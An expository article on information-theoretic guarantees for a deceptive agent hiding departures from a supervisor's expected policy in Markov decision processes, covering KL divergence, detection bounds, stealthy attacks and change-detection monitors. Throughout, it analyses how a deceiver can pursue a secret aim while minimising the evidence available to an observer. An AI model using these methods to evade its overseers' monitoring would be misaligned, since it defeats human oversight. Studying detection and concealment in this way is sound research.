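# What information-theoretic concealment guarantees in Markov decision processes assume, and where they fail

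## How concealment from an observer is measured

An agent that acts on another party's instructions may try to pursue an aim of its own secretly. Control theorists model the environment and the behaviour the other party expects, then prove limits on how reliably any statistical test could detect departures from that behaviour. Such a result is an information-theoretic concealment guarantee. The limit comes from a distance between the probability distribution of what the other party observes and the distribution of what it expects to observe.

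*Simulator-Driven Deceptive Control via Path Integral Approach* (Patil, Karabag and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a drone on a surveillance contract. The client wants the drone to fly fast to survey the area efficiently. The operator would prefer a gentler mode that saves the battery, but also wants to keep the contract. If flights vary by chance even when the operator obeys, some slow flying will look like ordinary variation. How far the operator can deviate without being detected depends on how much the distribution of its flights differs from the distribution under obedience, and this difference can be measured in more than one way.

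The deceiver is the party that departs from expectations, and the observer is the party that watches. Papers also use "agent", "attacker" or "adversary" for the deceiver, and "supervisor", "controller", "defender" or "victim" for the observer.

### A decision process with one choice

Much of this work models the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, an initial state, and a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. A policy gives the probability of each action. These probabilities can depend on everything that has happened so far, but under a stationary policy they depend only on the current state. Together, an MDP and a policy determine a path distribution, which gives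 the probability of each sequence of states that the agent might pass through. The reference policy is the policy that the observer expects the deceiver to follow.

*Deception in Supervisory Control* (Karabag, Ornik and Topcu, 2019) illustrates this with a small process in which the agent starts in state s0, moves once, and then stays where it lands. Action γ always leads to state s3, and action α always leads to one of the other states. Action β leads to s3 with probability 0.1 and to the two remaining states with probabilities 0.8 and 0.1. The reference policy is always to take β, so the observer expects the agent to reach s3 with probability 0.1. The deceptive agent needs to reach it with probability at least 0.2.

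Taking γ every time would more than meet that need and would be very conspicuous. By the measure that Karabag and colleagues adopt, the best choice is to take β about 89 per cent of the time and γ about 11 per cent. The deceiver then reaches s3 with probability 0.2, and the two other states keep their proportion of eight to one:

| State reached | Probability, reference | Probability, deceiver | Ratio (deceiver / reference) | Logarithm of ratio |
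|---|---|---|---|---|
| s3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 0.693 |
| Common other state | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.89 | −0.118 |
| Rare other state | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.89 | −0.118 |

In this set-up the observer sees which state the agent reaches but does not see the action.

### Two hypotheses and two kinds of error

The observer has a record of what happened and must decide whether the agent followed the reference policy or the deceiver's policy. A test is a rule, fixed in advance, that determines which records count as deception. A false alarm occurs when the observer declares deception and there was none, and a miss occurs when the observer fails to declare deception that did take place. An observer who never declares deception has no false alarms but misses every deception, while always declaring it has the opposite effect. In the example, a more sensible rule is to declare deception whenever the agent lands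 in s3, which gives a false-alarm probability of 0.1 and a miss probability of 0.8.

That rule is an example of a likelihood-ratio test. For each record, the observer divides its probability under the deceiver's policy by its probability under the reference policy, and raises the alarm when the ratio exceeds a threshold. Here the ratio is 2 for s3 and 8/9 for everything else, so any threshold between those values gives the same rule. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, published in 1933, no test with the same false-alarm rate has a lower miss rate. An observer who can tolerate a false-alarm rate of at most 5 per cent does best to toss a coin on seeing s3 and raise the alarm on heads, which increases the miss probability to 0.9.

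An observer must know the deceiver's full policy to compute the ratio, and one that does is called an informed observer. Patil and colleagues present this as the worst case for the deceiver. The assumption lets a guarantee cover every test at once, because if the informed observer's best test makes many errors, an observer who knows less and sees the same record cannot do better.

How many errors the best test makes depends on the total variation distance. Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, defines it as the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. Write D for the deceiver's distribution, R for the reference distribution and A for the set of records that trigger the alarm. The false-alarm probability is R(A) and the miss probability is 1 − D(A), so

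false alarm + miss = 1 − [D(A) − R(A)].

The best test maximizes the bracket, whose largest possible value is the total variation, so the test's two error probabilities sum to exactly one minus the total variation. In the example, the largest gap is at s3, 0.2 against 0.1. The total variation is 0.1 and the error sum is 0.9, which matches the 0.1 and 0.8 above. If deception and obedience were equally likely beforehand, an informed observer with this one record would be wrong 45 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing.

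### KL divergence and what it bounds

For a single move total variation gives the whole answer. Over long paths it is hard to work with, because there is no simple rule for assembling it from the individual steps. Patil, Morgenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks in Nonlinear Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the practical reason for a substitute: for a general policy the error probabilities of the best test are difficult to compute, and a planner needs a quantity that it can optimise. The usual substitute is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

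KL(D‖R) = Σ D(x) log [D(x) / R(x)],

where the sum runs over all possible records x. This is the average of the logarithms in the last column of the table when the deceiver is the one acting. A fifth of the time the record is s3 and counts 0.693 towards deception; the rest of the time it counts 0.118 towards innocence. The average is 0.2 × 0.693 − 0.8 × 0.118 = 0.044. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Always taking γ would have given log 10, or 2.30.

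Two inequalities turn this number into a statement about errors. Pinsker's inequality is

total variation ≤ √(KL / 2),

so the error sum is at least 1 − √(KL / 2). The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, in the form common in this literature, gives an error sum of at least ½ exp(−KL). For the example Pinsker's bound is 0.85 and the Bretagnolle-Huber bound is 0.48. The true value is 0.9, so both are correct and the second is very loose.

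The second bound, Bretagnolle-Huber, is useful when the divergence is large. Canonne points out that Pinsker's inequality gives no information once KL exceeds 2, because its bound on total variation is then above 1, the maximum possible value. The Bretagnolle-Huber bound remains informative for any finite KL. Canonne prefers its original, sharper form, total variation ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL)), and sees no clear advantage in the weaker version. In the example, the sharper form raises the lower bound on the error sum from 0.48 to 0.79. According to *On f-Divergences* (2018), Pinsker's inequality is tighter than this form only up to a KL of about 1.594 nats.

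Under both inequalities, a small KL divergence guarantees many errors, but a large one does not guarantee few. Suppose, in a variation on the example, that the reference policy always takes α, so an obedient agent never reaches s3, and that the deceiver needs to reach s3 with probability 0.1. Karabag and colleagues note that KL(D‖R) is then infinite, because the deceiver sometimes does what the reference policy rules out. Yet if the deceiver takes α otherwise, an observer who watches one run sees nothing unusual in nine runs out of ten. Total variation is still 0.1 and the best error sum is still 0.9, as before. An infinite divergence means that some possible record would be conclusive, but the deceiver may well never produce it.

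### Adding evidence and losing it

KL divergence owes its popularity in planning problems to the chain rule. The probability of a path is a product with one factor for each step, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. For policies that choose actions from the current state, the divergence between two path distributions is therefore

KL(paths) = expected sum, over steps t, of KL(deceiver's next step from s_t ‖ reference next step from s_t),

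where the expectation runs over the states that the deceiver visits. A departure that contributes 0.01 at a state the deceiver enters five times on average adds 0.05 to the total, and a departure at a state the deceiver never enters adds nothing. What "next step" means depends on what the observer sees. Karabag and colleagues compare the distributions of the next state. In the drone paper the observer sees actions too, so Patil and colleagues compare the distributions of the action; the transition probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel.

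KL divergence also adds up over independent repetitions, so n runs of the example give n times 0.044. After 45 runs the sum reaches 2.0, where Pinsker's bound on the error sum is zero and the Bretagnolle-Huber bound is 0.07. The total evidence is the KL divergence between everything the observer sees under deception and under the reference policy, and the evidence rate is its long-run average per time step.

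A second property, the data-processing inequality, applies to an observer who sees less than the full record. If both distributions pass through the same transformation, such as merging two states or deleting a column of the log, the KL divergence between them cannot rise. How far it falls depends on what the observer loses. If the observer in the example cannot tell the two ordinary states apart, the divergence stays at 0.044, because the ratio is 8/9 for both and telling them apart would provide no evidence. If the observer instead cannot tell s3 from the common ordinary state, the merged state has probability 0.911 under the deceiver and 0.900 under the reference, and the divergence drops to 0.0007.

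Because the inequality holds in only one direction, a bound on the divergence for partial observations does not bound the divergence for the full record. Here the divergence is 0.044 when the observer sees only the state reached, but it is infinite when the observer also sees the actions, because the deceiver sometimes takes γ and an obedient agent never does.

### The two directions of KL divergence

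KL divergence, unlike total variation, depends on the order of the two distributions. In the example, the divergence of the deceiver from the reference, KL(D‖R), is 0.044, and the divergence of the reference from the deceiver, KL(R‖D), is 0.1 × log(0.1/0.2) + 0.9 × log(0.9/0.8) = 0.037. KL(R‖D) is the average evidence for innocence that an obedient agent produces. The order hardly matters for the bounds on the error sum. Pinsker's inequality holds with either divergence because total variation is symmetric, and using 0.037 improves the bound slightly, from 0.85 to 0.86.

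The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence matters a good deal over many observations. The Chernoff-Stein lemma describes how quickly errors become rare under the best test for each number n of independent repetitions. If the observer holds the miss rate fixed, the false-alarm probability shrinks roughly like exp(−n KL(D‖R)), where KL(D‖R) is the divergence of the deceiver from the reference. If the observer holds the false-alarm rate fixed, the miss probability shrinks roughly like exp(−n KL(R‖D)). The two divergences are called error exponents. In the example, cutting the false-alarm probability by a factor of ten takes about 52 more runs, and cutting the miss probability by the same factor takes about 63.

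The gap is larger in the variation where an obedient agent never reaches s3. An observer who raises an alarm only on seeing s3 never raises a false one, consistent with the infinite value of KL(D‖R). The probability of a miss after n runs is 0.9^n = exp(−0.105n), where 0.105 is KL(R‖D). Detection therefore takes seven runs to become more likely than not, but a deceiver who looked only at the infinite value would conclude that concealment was hopeless from the start.

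These exponents apply in the limit of long observation. Patil and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 paper that KL divergence may be the wrong measure of stealth over a finite horizon, and they leave finding a better one to future work.

Some papers are inconsistent or wrong about the direction of the divergence. In the same paper, Patil and colleagues cap false alarms and give the divergence of the attack from normal operation as the exponent of the miss probability. By the lemma, the exponent should be the divergence of normal operation from the attack. The two would be equal if the attack added a fixed bias to the system's natural disturbances, but the paper's optimal attack adjusts its bias to the state of the system, so they can differ. *Optimal Deceptive and Reference Policies for Supervisory Control* (Karabag, Ornik and Topcu, 2019) has a milder inconsistency. The reference comes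 first in the text's name for the measure, but the deceiver comes first in the optimisation problem. The later version of the work puts the deceiver first in both places.

That order affects how to read the guarantees. In the drone paper, the observer picks a threshold to obtain a chosen false-alarm rate, and the deceiver then cares about the miss probability. Over a long series of observations, KL(R‖D) governs that probability, but the planning problem minimises KL(D‖R). The two divergences are close when the policies are close, as 0.044 and 0.037 are, but they can differ greatly if the deceptive policy occasionally does something the reference policy almost never does.

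### Four views of what a guarantee should promise

Researchers share most of these tools but disagree about how to use them. Karabag and colleagues require a path distribution close to the reference. Patil and colleagues take their measure of stealth from research on attacks against control systems, which uses error exponents over long operation. In *Deception in Optimal Control*, Ornik and Topcu (2018) start with an adversary who is trying to learn the agent's intentions, so the way the observer makes inferences is part of the problem. In a fourth approach, the observer also acts, choosing the reference policy or the controls with deception in mind. In the table, a modelled observer is one whose way of making inferences is fixed and written into the deceiver's planning problem.

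| View | What should stay small | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to a reference policy | Total evidence | The reference policy is fixed, stationary and known to the deceiver; both sides know the dynamics; the observer sees states but not actions |
| Evidence per step | Evidence rate | Operation lasts long enough for error exponents to describe the errors; long-run averages settle down |
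| A model of the observer | The modelled observer's belief in the true aim | The deceiver knows how the observer infers; the observer does not change method |
| The observer's best reply | The deceiver's exposure after the observer has adapted | The observer knows what the deceiver wants and can change the reference policy or the controls |

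## The view that closeness to a reference policy conceals

In a random environment, a deceiver has an excuse whenever chance could have produced the same outcome. Karabag and colleagues call this excuse plausibility and base their account of deception on it. The observer expects each outcome with a certain probability, and the deceiver tries to complete its own task while changing those probabilities as little as possible. The problem is to find the policy whose path distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the reference path distribution, among all policies that complete the deceiver's task with a required probability.

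The solution consists of a policy and the total evidence that an informed observer gains, on average, from one episode (one complete run of the task) under that policy. No deceiver in that environment can produce less evidence on average without completing the task less reliably.

### The deceiver's task

The deceiver must reach one of a set of target states with probability at least ν, by any route and at any time during the episode. In the four-state example, the target is s3 and ν is 0.2. An earlier version of the work has a more realistic example, a street map of part of San Francisco. The reference policy imitates average drivers, who pass a certain high-crime intersection with probability 0.28. The deceiver wants to pass it with probability 0.9 to patrol it.

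Many other tasks reduce to this form if the state also records what the agent has done so far. For example, "visit the depot, then the harbour" becomes "reach any state whose record shows both visits in that order". This works for every task that can be completed in a finite number of steps, but not for "keep returning to the harbour for ever", which is never complete.

The threshold ν allows the deceiver to fail in some episodes. In the four-state example it misses the target in four episodes out of five, and those episodes look slightly more innocent than average. Patil and colleagues replace the threshold with a cost, so their deceiver minimises its expected cost plus a fixed weight λ times the divergence, over a fixed number of steps. A large λ makes the deceiver cautious, but this version doesn't specify how well it must do its task.

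### Why the problem is convex

Karabag and colleagues search over expected residence times, which their later text calls occupation measures, rather than over the action probabilities in each state. The probability of a path is a product of many action probabilities, so the chance of reaching the target depends on them in a complicated way. The expected residence time of an action in a state is the average number of times per episode that the agent takes that action there. If an agent reaches a junction twice per episode on average and turns left on three quarters of its visits, the residence time for turning left there is 1.5. Dividing the residence time by the average number of visits to the state recovers the action probability.

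The constraints are linear in these variables. Residence times cannot be negative. The expected number of departures from a state must equal the expected number of arrivals, plus one if the agent starts there. The agent enters the target at most once, so the expected number of arrivals there equals the probability of reaching it, which must be at least ν.

The divergence is

KL = Σ y(s,q) log { y(s,q) / [x(s) R(q|s)] },

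where the sum runs over pairs of states s and q at which the deceiver may differ from the reference. Here x(s) is the expected number of visits to s, y(s,q) is the expected number of moves from s to q, and R(q|s) is the probability of that move under the reference policy. Each term compares how often the deceiver makes a move with how often an obedient agent would make it after the same number of visits.

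This function is convex, which means that the divergence for the average of two sets of residence times is at most the average of their two divergences. To see why, suppose the deceiver tosses a coin before the episode to choose between two acceptable policies and follows the chosen one throughout. Its residence times are the average of the two policies' residence times. An observer who does not see the coin has no more evidence than one who does, so the divergence is at most the average. Karabag and colleagues also prove that a stationary policy can match the residence times of the coin-tossing plan without increasing the divergence.

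In a convex problem, any local minimum that a standard solver finds is also the global minimum. In a non-convex problem, a planner might stop at a policy with a divergence of 0.9 without learning that 0.3 was possible. The observer's problem, choosing a reference policy that makes deception as conspicuous as possible, has no such convex form, and Karabag and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard.

### The four-state example checked

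In the four-state example, the agent makes one choice, in s0, so the residence times there are the action probabilities. If the deceiver takes the direct action γ with probability g and the reference action β otherwise, it reaches s3 with probability g + 0.1(1 − g). This equals 0.2 when g = 1/9, so the deceiver takes γ with probability 0.11 and β with probability 0.89. This confirms the mixture that Karabag and colleagues report, and therefore its divergence of 0.044, compared with 2.30 for γ alone.

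No other mixture does better than that of β and γ, even though the deceiver could also use α, which always leads to the same ordinary state. Suppose the observer learns only whether the agent reached s3. The probability of this is 0.2 under the deceiver's policy and 0.1 under the reference policy, so the divergence is 0.2 log(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 log(0.8/0.9) = 0.044. By the data-processing inequality, the divergence for the full record cannot be smaller, so the mixture of β and γ is optimal. A deceiver that took γ a fifth of the time and α otherwise would also reach s3 with probability 0.2, but its divergence would be at least 0.14 because one of the ordinary states would never appear.

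The same calculation gives the price of a more ambitious task:

| Required probability of s3 | Share of γ | KL divergence | Bretagnolle-Huber bound on error sum | Actual error sum, best test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.044 | 0.48 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.154 | 0.43 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.511 | 0.30 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 1.758 | 0.09 | 0.2 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 2.303 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

An obedient agent reaches s3 with probability 0.1. If a deceiver raises its own probability of reaching s3 from 0.2 to 0.3, its excess over the obedient agent doubles, but the divergence grows by a factor of about 3.5. Small departures therefore produce disproportionately little divergence, which explains much of this view's appeal.

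### A bound on every test

The strongest argument for minimising KL divergence is that the resulting bound holds however the observer reaches a verdict. Patil and colleagues apply the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality to an arbitrary set of alarm records, which could come from a likelihood-ratio test, a trained classifier or a supervisor reading logs. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) restates the result for the same problem.

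Suppose a deceiver limits its total evidence to 0.5 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, which is tighter at that level, the observer's false-alarm and miss rates must add up to at least 0.5. An observer who tolerates false alarms in 5 per cent of honest episodes must therefore miss at least 45 per cent of deceptive ones. This holds as long as the observer decides using only the record that the divergence covers.

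Karabag and colleagues rely on a different argument, taken from hypothesis testing. The KL divergence is the average log-likelihood ratio when the deceiver is acting, and they conclude that the policy that minimises it is, in expectation, the most likely to escape detection. That conclusion is too strong, because detection also depends on how the ratio varies from run to run. The policy with the lowest average may not have the lowest chance of crossing the observer's threshold.

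Suppose a deceiver must reach a target with probability 0.1 and can get there by a bridge or a tunnel. An obedient agent crosses the bridge in 1 per cent of episodes and never uses the tunnel. A deceiver that crosses the bridge in 10 per cent of episodes has a KL divergence of 0.14 from the reference, and the best test on one episode has an error sum of 0.91. A deceiver that takes the tunnel in about 9 per cent of episodes and otherwise follows the reference has an infinite divergence, but the error sum is 0.909. The two policies are therefore almost equally hard to detect from one episode. Minimising KL divergence gives the best guarantee available from the Bretagnolle-Huber and Pinsker bounds, but the policy with the best guarantee need not be the one most likely to escape detection.

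### The likeliest accident

Karabag and colleagues also justify their choice with Sanov's theorem, which describes how likely a large sample is to look unlike the distribution that produced it. In the four-state example, an obedient agent ends an average of ten out of 100 independent episodes in s3. By Sanov's theorem, the probability that at least 20% of episodes end there shrinks roughly like exp(−n × 0.044) as the number of episodes n grows. For n = 100 this gives 0.012, while the exact binomial probability is 0.002, so the theorem describes the rate of decline well but approximates the probability itself only loosely.

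The theorem also implies that if 20 of the 100 obedient episodes end in s3 by accident, the other 80 most likely split between the two ordinary states in the usual proportion, about 71 to 9. The optimal deceiver produces the same split, so its episodes resemble the most probable way for an honest agent to complete the deceiver's task by luck. An observer therefore learns nothing more from how the other 80 episodes ended.

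This is a good reason to prefer one deceptive policy to another, but it does not show that the preferred policy is well hidden. An observer who sees 20 arrivals in 100 episodes need not attribute them to chance. The record is about 85 times more probable under the deceiver's policy than under the reference, and an observer who thought deception even moderately likely beforehand would conclude that the agent was deceptive. Sanov's theorem identifies the most plausible innocent explanation, but how plausible that explanation is depends on the size of the divergence.

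The argument also has a gap. Karabag and colleagues state that the probability of the accident is approximately exp(−n KL), where KL is the divergence of the optimal deceptive policy. But Sanov's theorem takes the minimum over all path distributions that reach the target often enough. A deceiver can produce only those that some policy generates, because it chooses the actions but the environment determines the next state. This makes no difference in the four-state example, since γ always leads to s3.

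Suppose instead that γ leads to s3 or the rare ordinary state with equal probability. To reach s3 with probability 0.2, the deceiver must now also reach the rare state with probability 0.2. Its divergence rises to 0.105, while the rate for the honest accident stays at 0.044. In 100 episodes, the deceiver ends about 60 times in the common state and 20 times in the rare one. An honest agent that reached s3 just as often by luck would end about 71 times in the common state and 9 times in the rare one. The deceiver's extra visits to the rare state are further evidence that it cannot remove.

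The equation therefore holds only if the deceiver has enough control over where it goes. Deterministic dynamics provide that control when the observer records the same paths that the deceiver chooses. In the deterministic case that Patil and colleagues solve, the optimal deceiver takes each path with probability proportional to its reference probability times a factor that falls exponentially with the path's cost. It can imitate the lucky honest agent exactly. In a random environment, the deceiver may be unable to reach the lower limit on divergence given by Sanov's theorem.

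In simulations for the earlier version of their work, Karabag, Ornik and Topcu compared the KL criterion with two simpler criteria that keep the deceiver's residence times close to those of the reference, as measured by the sum of the absolute or squared differences. The simpler criteria generated paths that were individually more probable under the reference policy, while the KL criterion generated paths whose probabilities were more like those of honest runs in which the target had come up unusually often.

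KL divergence depends on how varied an agent's paths are, as well as on how probable each path is under the reference policy. In the four-state example, an agent that always landed in the common state would produce the most ordinary record in each episode. After 30 episodes, however, it would be conspicuous, because an obedient agent has only about a one in 800 chance of landing there every time. An observer who looked only for individually improbable paths could still find the KL-based policy more suspicious than its simpler rivals. The universal bound limits how well that observer can detect the policy, but it does not guarantee that the KL-based policy is the best one against every test.

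### What the formulation assumes

The result assumes, as Karabag and colleagues state, that both sides know the MDP, the reference policy is stationary, and the observer sees transitions but not actions. The deceiver must also know the reference policy, which is natural here because the observer gives it that policy as an instruction. With the policy and the transition probabilities, the deceiver can calculate exactly how probable each departure would have been if it had obeyed. If it has either one wrong, it will miscalculate the divergence it has achieved.

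A stationary reference policy keeps the problem small. If the policy changed with time, the planner would have to treat the same place at different times as different states, and there could be too many to handle. Karabag and colleagues regard the restriction as mild, because an observer who wants to reach several absorbing targets with the highest attainable probabilities needs only a stationary policy. Hidden actions help the deceiver more, because it can take γ in the four-state example and attribute the arrival in s3 to an unlucky outcome of β.

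### Departures that no finite guarantee covers

The divergence is infinite if the deceiver's policy can produce even one transition that is impossible under the reference policy. Karabag and colleagues therefore check for a finite optimum by removing from the model every action that could cause such a transition. A finite optimum exists if the deceiver can still reach its target with the required probability.

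It follows that an obedient agent must have some chance of completing the deceiver's task by accident. Let p be that chance. The observer could ignore everything except whether the agent reached the target, so the total evidence is at least

ν log(ν/p) + (1 − ν) log[(1 − ν)/(1 − p)].

As p approaches zero, this lower limit grows without bound. If an obedient agent completes a task once in a million episodes and the deceiver wants to complete it nine times in ten, the limit is about 12 nats, regardless of the environment's structure. The Bretagnolle-Huber bound on the error sum is then about three in a million, which is too small to protect the deceiver. The formulation can guarantee concealment for aims that the reference policy already achieves fairly often, but it is of little use to a deceiver whose aim is unrelated to the assigned task.

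A simulated grid world in the earlier version of the work shows how quickly the room for concealment disappears. The agent moves on a 20-by-20 grid, where each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.7 and in one of the other directions otherwise. The reference policy takes the agent to a yellow cell and then to a green one as quickly as possible. The deceiver aims to reach a red cell with probability 0.3, while an agent that follows the reference policy reaches it with probability 3 in 100,000.

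The optimal deceiver obeys until it reaches the yellow cell and then drifts towards the red one, as if random errors in its movement had carried it there. Its divergence is 2.975, and the researchers call the policy easy to detect. The lower limit from p and ν alone is 2.51, so even in the researchers' own example, the deceiver produces more evidence than the most likely accident would.

With a less direct reference policy, under which an obedient agent reaches the red cell with probability 0.007, the divergence falls to 0.899. The researchers call the deceiver hard to detect in this case. The guarantee does not establish this, though it may be true. Pinsker's inequality, the tightest of the bounds at this value, implies only that the observer's two error probabilities sum to at least 0.33.

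Patil and colleagues point out that if both the dynamics and the reference policy are deterministic, any departure from the policy risks giving the observer certain proof of it. Their deceiver therefore needs a random reference policy. An observer might provide one for innocent reasons, such as robustness, exploration or unmodeled dynamics, but the randomness would also help the deceiver hide.

Even moves that are possible under the reference policy make the divergence too large if the deceiver repeats them forever. Suppose the reference policy eventually brings the agent into a set of states it never leaves, such as the loop of a patrol route, and the deceiver's target lies outside that set. Leaving the loop is impossible under the reference policy, so doing it makes the divergence infinite. Staying in the loop but behaving differently there adds evidence of deception without bringing the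 target any closer. Karabag and colleagues conclude that the deceiver should copy the reference policy from the moment it enters such a set. It should also copy the reference policy once it has reached its own target, because it no longer has a reason to deviate.

The deceiver cannot avoid this by delaying its entry indefinitely. Suppose an obedient agent waiting at a dock leaves with probability 0.1 at each step. A deceiver that always stays adds log(1/0.9), or about 0.105 nats, to the KL divergence at each step. After 20 steps the total exceeds 2 nats, and Pinsker's inequality no longer guarantees any concealment. Karabag and colleagues prove more generally that when the optimum is finite, the optimal deceiver makes only a finite expected number of visits to the states where it may differ from the reference.

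A finite divergence therefore covers a temporary departure, though the consequences can still be permanent. In the four-state example, the deceiver departs from its instructions in a single choice and then stays in s3 forever, as an obedient agent would if it had arrived there by chance. The formulation excludes a deceiver whose aim requires it to behave differently for as long as it operates.

The divergence is infinite for both this deceiver and the one in the tunnel, but for different reasons. One episode with the tunnel gives conclusive proof 9 per cent of the time and otherwise almost no evidence, however closely the observer studies it. A permanent departure on the patrol loop may never include a conclusive move, but the evidence accumulates. If the deceiver flies each lap slightly too slowly and adds 0.001 nats per lap, the total reaches 2 nats after 2,000 laps and 10 nats after 10,000.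 An informed observer who watches long enough can make both kinds of error as rare as desired. The operator of the battery-saving drone wants to fly gently throughout a long contract, and the total evidence of this grows without limit as the laps continue.

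## The dispute over evidence per step and total evidence

Total evidence grows without limit after a permanent departure, so some researchers measure concealment by evidence per step, which stays finite. Others object that an observer who keeps watching will eventually detect the deceiver if this rate is above zero. Much of the disagreement is about how long the observer watches and whether the deceiver knows this in advance.

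### A limit on how fast false alarms disappear

*Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta, 2017) studies a controller that sends commands to a machine over a channel that an attacker has taken over. The controller sees noisy sensor readings of what the machine does, but not the altered commands. The machine is linear with Gaussian noise, so it is not a finite MDP, but the definition of concealment also applies to finite MDPs.

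The definition considers every detector whose miss probability stays at or below a fixed level at all times. As readings accumulate, such a detector can demand stronger evidence before it raises the alarm, so its false-alarm probability falls. Bai and colleagues call an attack ε-stealthy if no such detector's false-alarm probability falls exponentially faster than ε:

lim sup (k → ∞) of −(1/k) log(false-alarm probability after k steps) ≤ ε.

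With ε = 0.01, the false-alarm probability shrinks no faster than roughly exp(−0.01k), or by a factor of ten every 230 steps. The attacker can let the observer's doubt disappear eventually, as long as it limits how quickly that happens.

Bai and colleagues prove that an attack meets this definition if its evidence rate is at most ε and it is ergodic, meaning that long-run averages settle to the same values in every run. The log-likelihood ratio after k steps is a sum of k contributions. In an ergodic attack with evidence rate r, their average settles at r, so the likelihood ratio is close to exp(rk) in almost every attacked run. A detector that seldom misses attacks therefore cannot set its threshold much higher than exp(rk). Records near that threshold are about exp(rk) times as probable under attack as in normal operation, so normal operation produces them with probability about exp(−rk).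 The Chernoff-Stein lemma makes this argument rigorous. The deceiver's distribution comes first in the divergence because the observer holds the probability of a miss fixed while the probability of a false alarm shrinks.

The rate has two parts. One measures how much an attack changes the distribution of each of the controller's prediction errors, and the other measures how well past errors predict the next one. These errors are independent in normal operation, so an attack that correlates them can produce evidence even if each error looks ordinary on its own.

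Bai and colleagues then bound the damage that a given rate allows. For a system with one sensor output, an ε-stealthy attack can multiply the long-run variance of the controller's prediction errors by at most 1 + u, where u − log(1 + u) = 2ε. At ε = 0.01 the variance can rise by about 21 per cent. At ε = 0 an attacker of this kind is perfectly hidden but cannot raise the variance at all.

The requirement that every run look alike in the long term matters more than the theorem implies. Suppose the attacker tosses a coin before it starts. On heads it attacks with an evidence rate of 0.02, and on tails it does nothing, so the average rate is 0.01. A detector that misses at most 5 per cent of this attacker's runs must raise the alarm in at least 90 per cent of the tails runs, which are identical to normal operation. Its false-alarm probability therefore never drops below 0.9, and at that miss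 level the attack is ε-stealthy for every positive ε. Bai and colleagues state that a rate above ε rules out ε-stealthiness even for attacks that are not ergodic. The coin-tossing attacker is a counterexample, and their proof of this claim applies Jensen's inequality in the wrong direction.

### Detecting a change at an unknown time

The test above compares a run attacked from the beginning with a run that is normal throughout. More often, a supervisor watches a system that works properly for a long time and may then change at an unknown time. If the supervisor adds up evidence from the start, the evidence from the normal period offsets any later evidence of an attack. Quickest change detection is the branch of statistics that deals with this problem.

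Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, apply it to MDPs. Their victim follows a stationary policy. The adversary sees the state and the victim's chosen action, and may substitute another action. The victim sees the states and its own intended actions but not the substitutions. Earlier work on such attacks limited the distance between the original and altered signals. Russo and Proutiere object that such a limit does not account for the system's dynamics or the victim's detector.

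They judge a detector by two quantities. The mean time to a false alarm, T, is how long the detector runs on average before it raises an alarm when there is no attack. The worst-case delay is the longest expected wait from the start of an attack to the alarm, over all starting times and everything that might have happened before. As T grows, the shortest possible worst-case delay approaches

ln(T) / I,

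where I is the information rate. To calculate it, take the KL divergence between the distribution of the next state under attack and its distribution under the intended action, then average over the states that the attacked system visits in the long run. This is the evidence rate for their setting, and they call an attack ε-stealthy if I is at most ε.

A rough argument for the formula starts with a detector that usually raises the alarm within m steps of an attack's start. The records that trigger it have a probability near one under attack, so they must have a probability of at least about exp(−mI) in any window of m steps under normal operation. False alarms then occur in at least about one in exp(mI) windows. To limit them to one in T steps, the observer needs m to be at least about ln(T)/I.

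The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, achieves this delay in the limit. The observer keeps a running score, adds the log-likelihood ratio of each new observation, and resets the score to zero whenever it would become negative. The observer raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Because of the resets, a long period without an attack cannot offset the evidence of a later one.

Suppose the agent in the four-state example now returns to s0 after each move, so it faces the same choice at every step, and the deceiver takes γ instead of β in 5 per cent of steps. This raises the probability of landing in s3 from 0.1 to 0.145. Each arrival in s3 adds 0.372 to the score, and any other outcome subtracts 0.051. While the agent is obedient, the score falls by an average of 0.009 per step and keeps returning to zero. Once the deception starts, it rises by an average of 0.010 per step, which is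 the information rate.

For independent observations, a threshold of ln(T) guarantees a mean time to a false alarm of at least T. An observer who accepts one false alarm in 10,000 steps can therefore set the threshold at 9.2, which a score rising by 0.01 per step reaches in about 920 steps. Making false alarms a hundred times rarer increases the delay only to about 1,380 steps, but halving the information rate doubles the delay.

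These figures overstate how long the deceiver has. A threshold of 9.2 would in fact produce a false alarm only about once in a million steps at this rate, because each unsuccessful climb from zero takes up time as well. The observer can lower the threshold to about 4.7 and still have only one false alarm in 10,000 steps. If the attack is a steady shift in Gaussian noise and the observer watches continuously, the shortest worst-case delay has an exact solution. With one false alarm in 10,000 steps, it compares with the formula as follows:

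| Information rate | Delay from ln(T)/I | Exact delay, Gaussian shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 92 | 59 |
| 0.01 | 921 | 367 |
| 0.001 | 9,210 | 1,680 |
| 0.0001 | 92,100 | 4,640 |

The last row shows that the formula fails for very small rates. An observer who ignored the data and raised the alarm at random once in 10,000 steps would have a delay of 10,000 steps, far less than the formula's 92,100. The formula is accurate only when the mean time to a false alarm is many times longer than 1/I. A deceiver that relied on it at a rate of 0.0001 would expect 20 times as long before detection as it really has.

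Russo and Proutiere compared attacks in a simulation where the victim manages an inventory under uncertain demand. One attack limited the distance between the original and substituted actions, and another limited a bound on the information rate. They tuned both to cause similar losses, and the second took roughly three times as long to detect. This is good evidence that a statistical measure predicts detection better than the distance between actions does.

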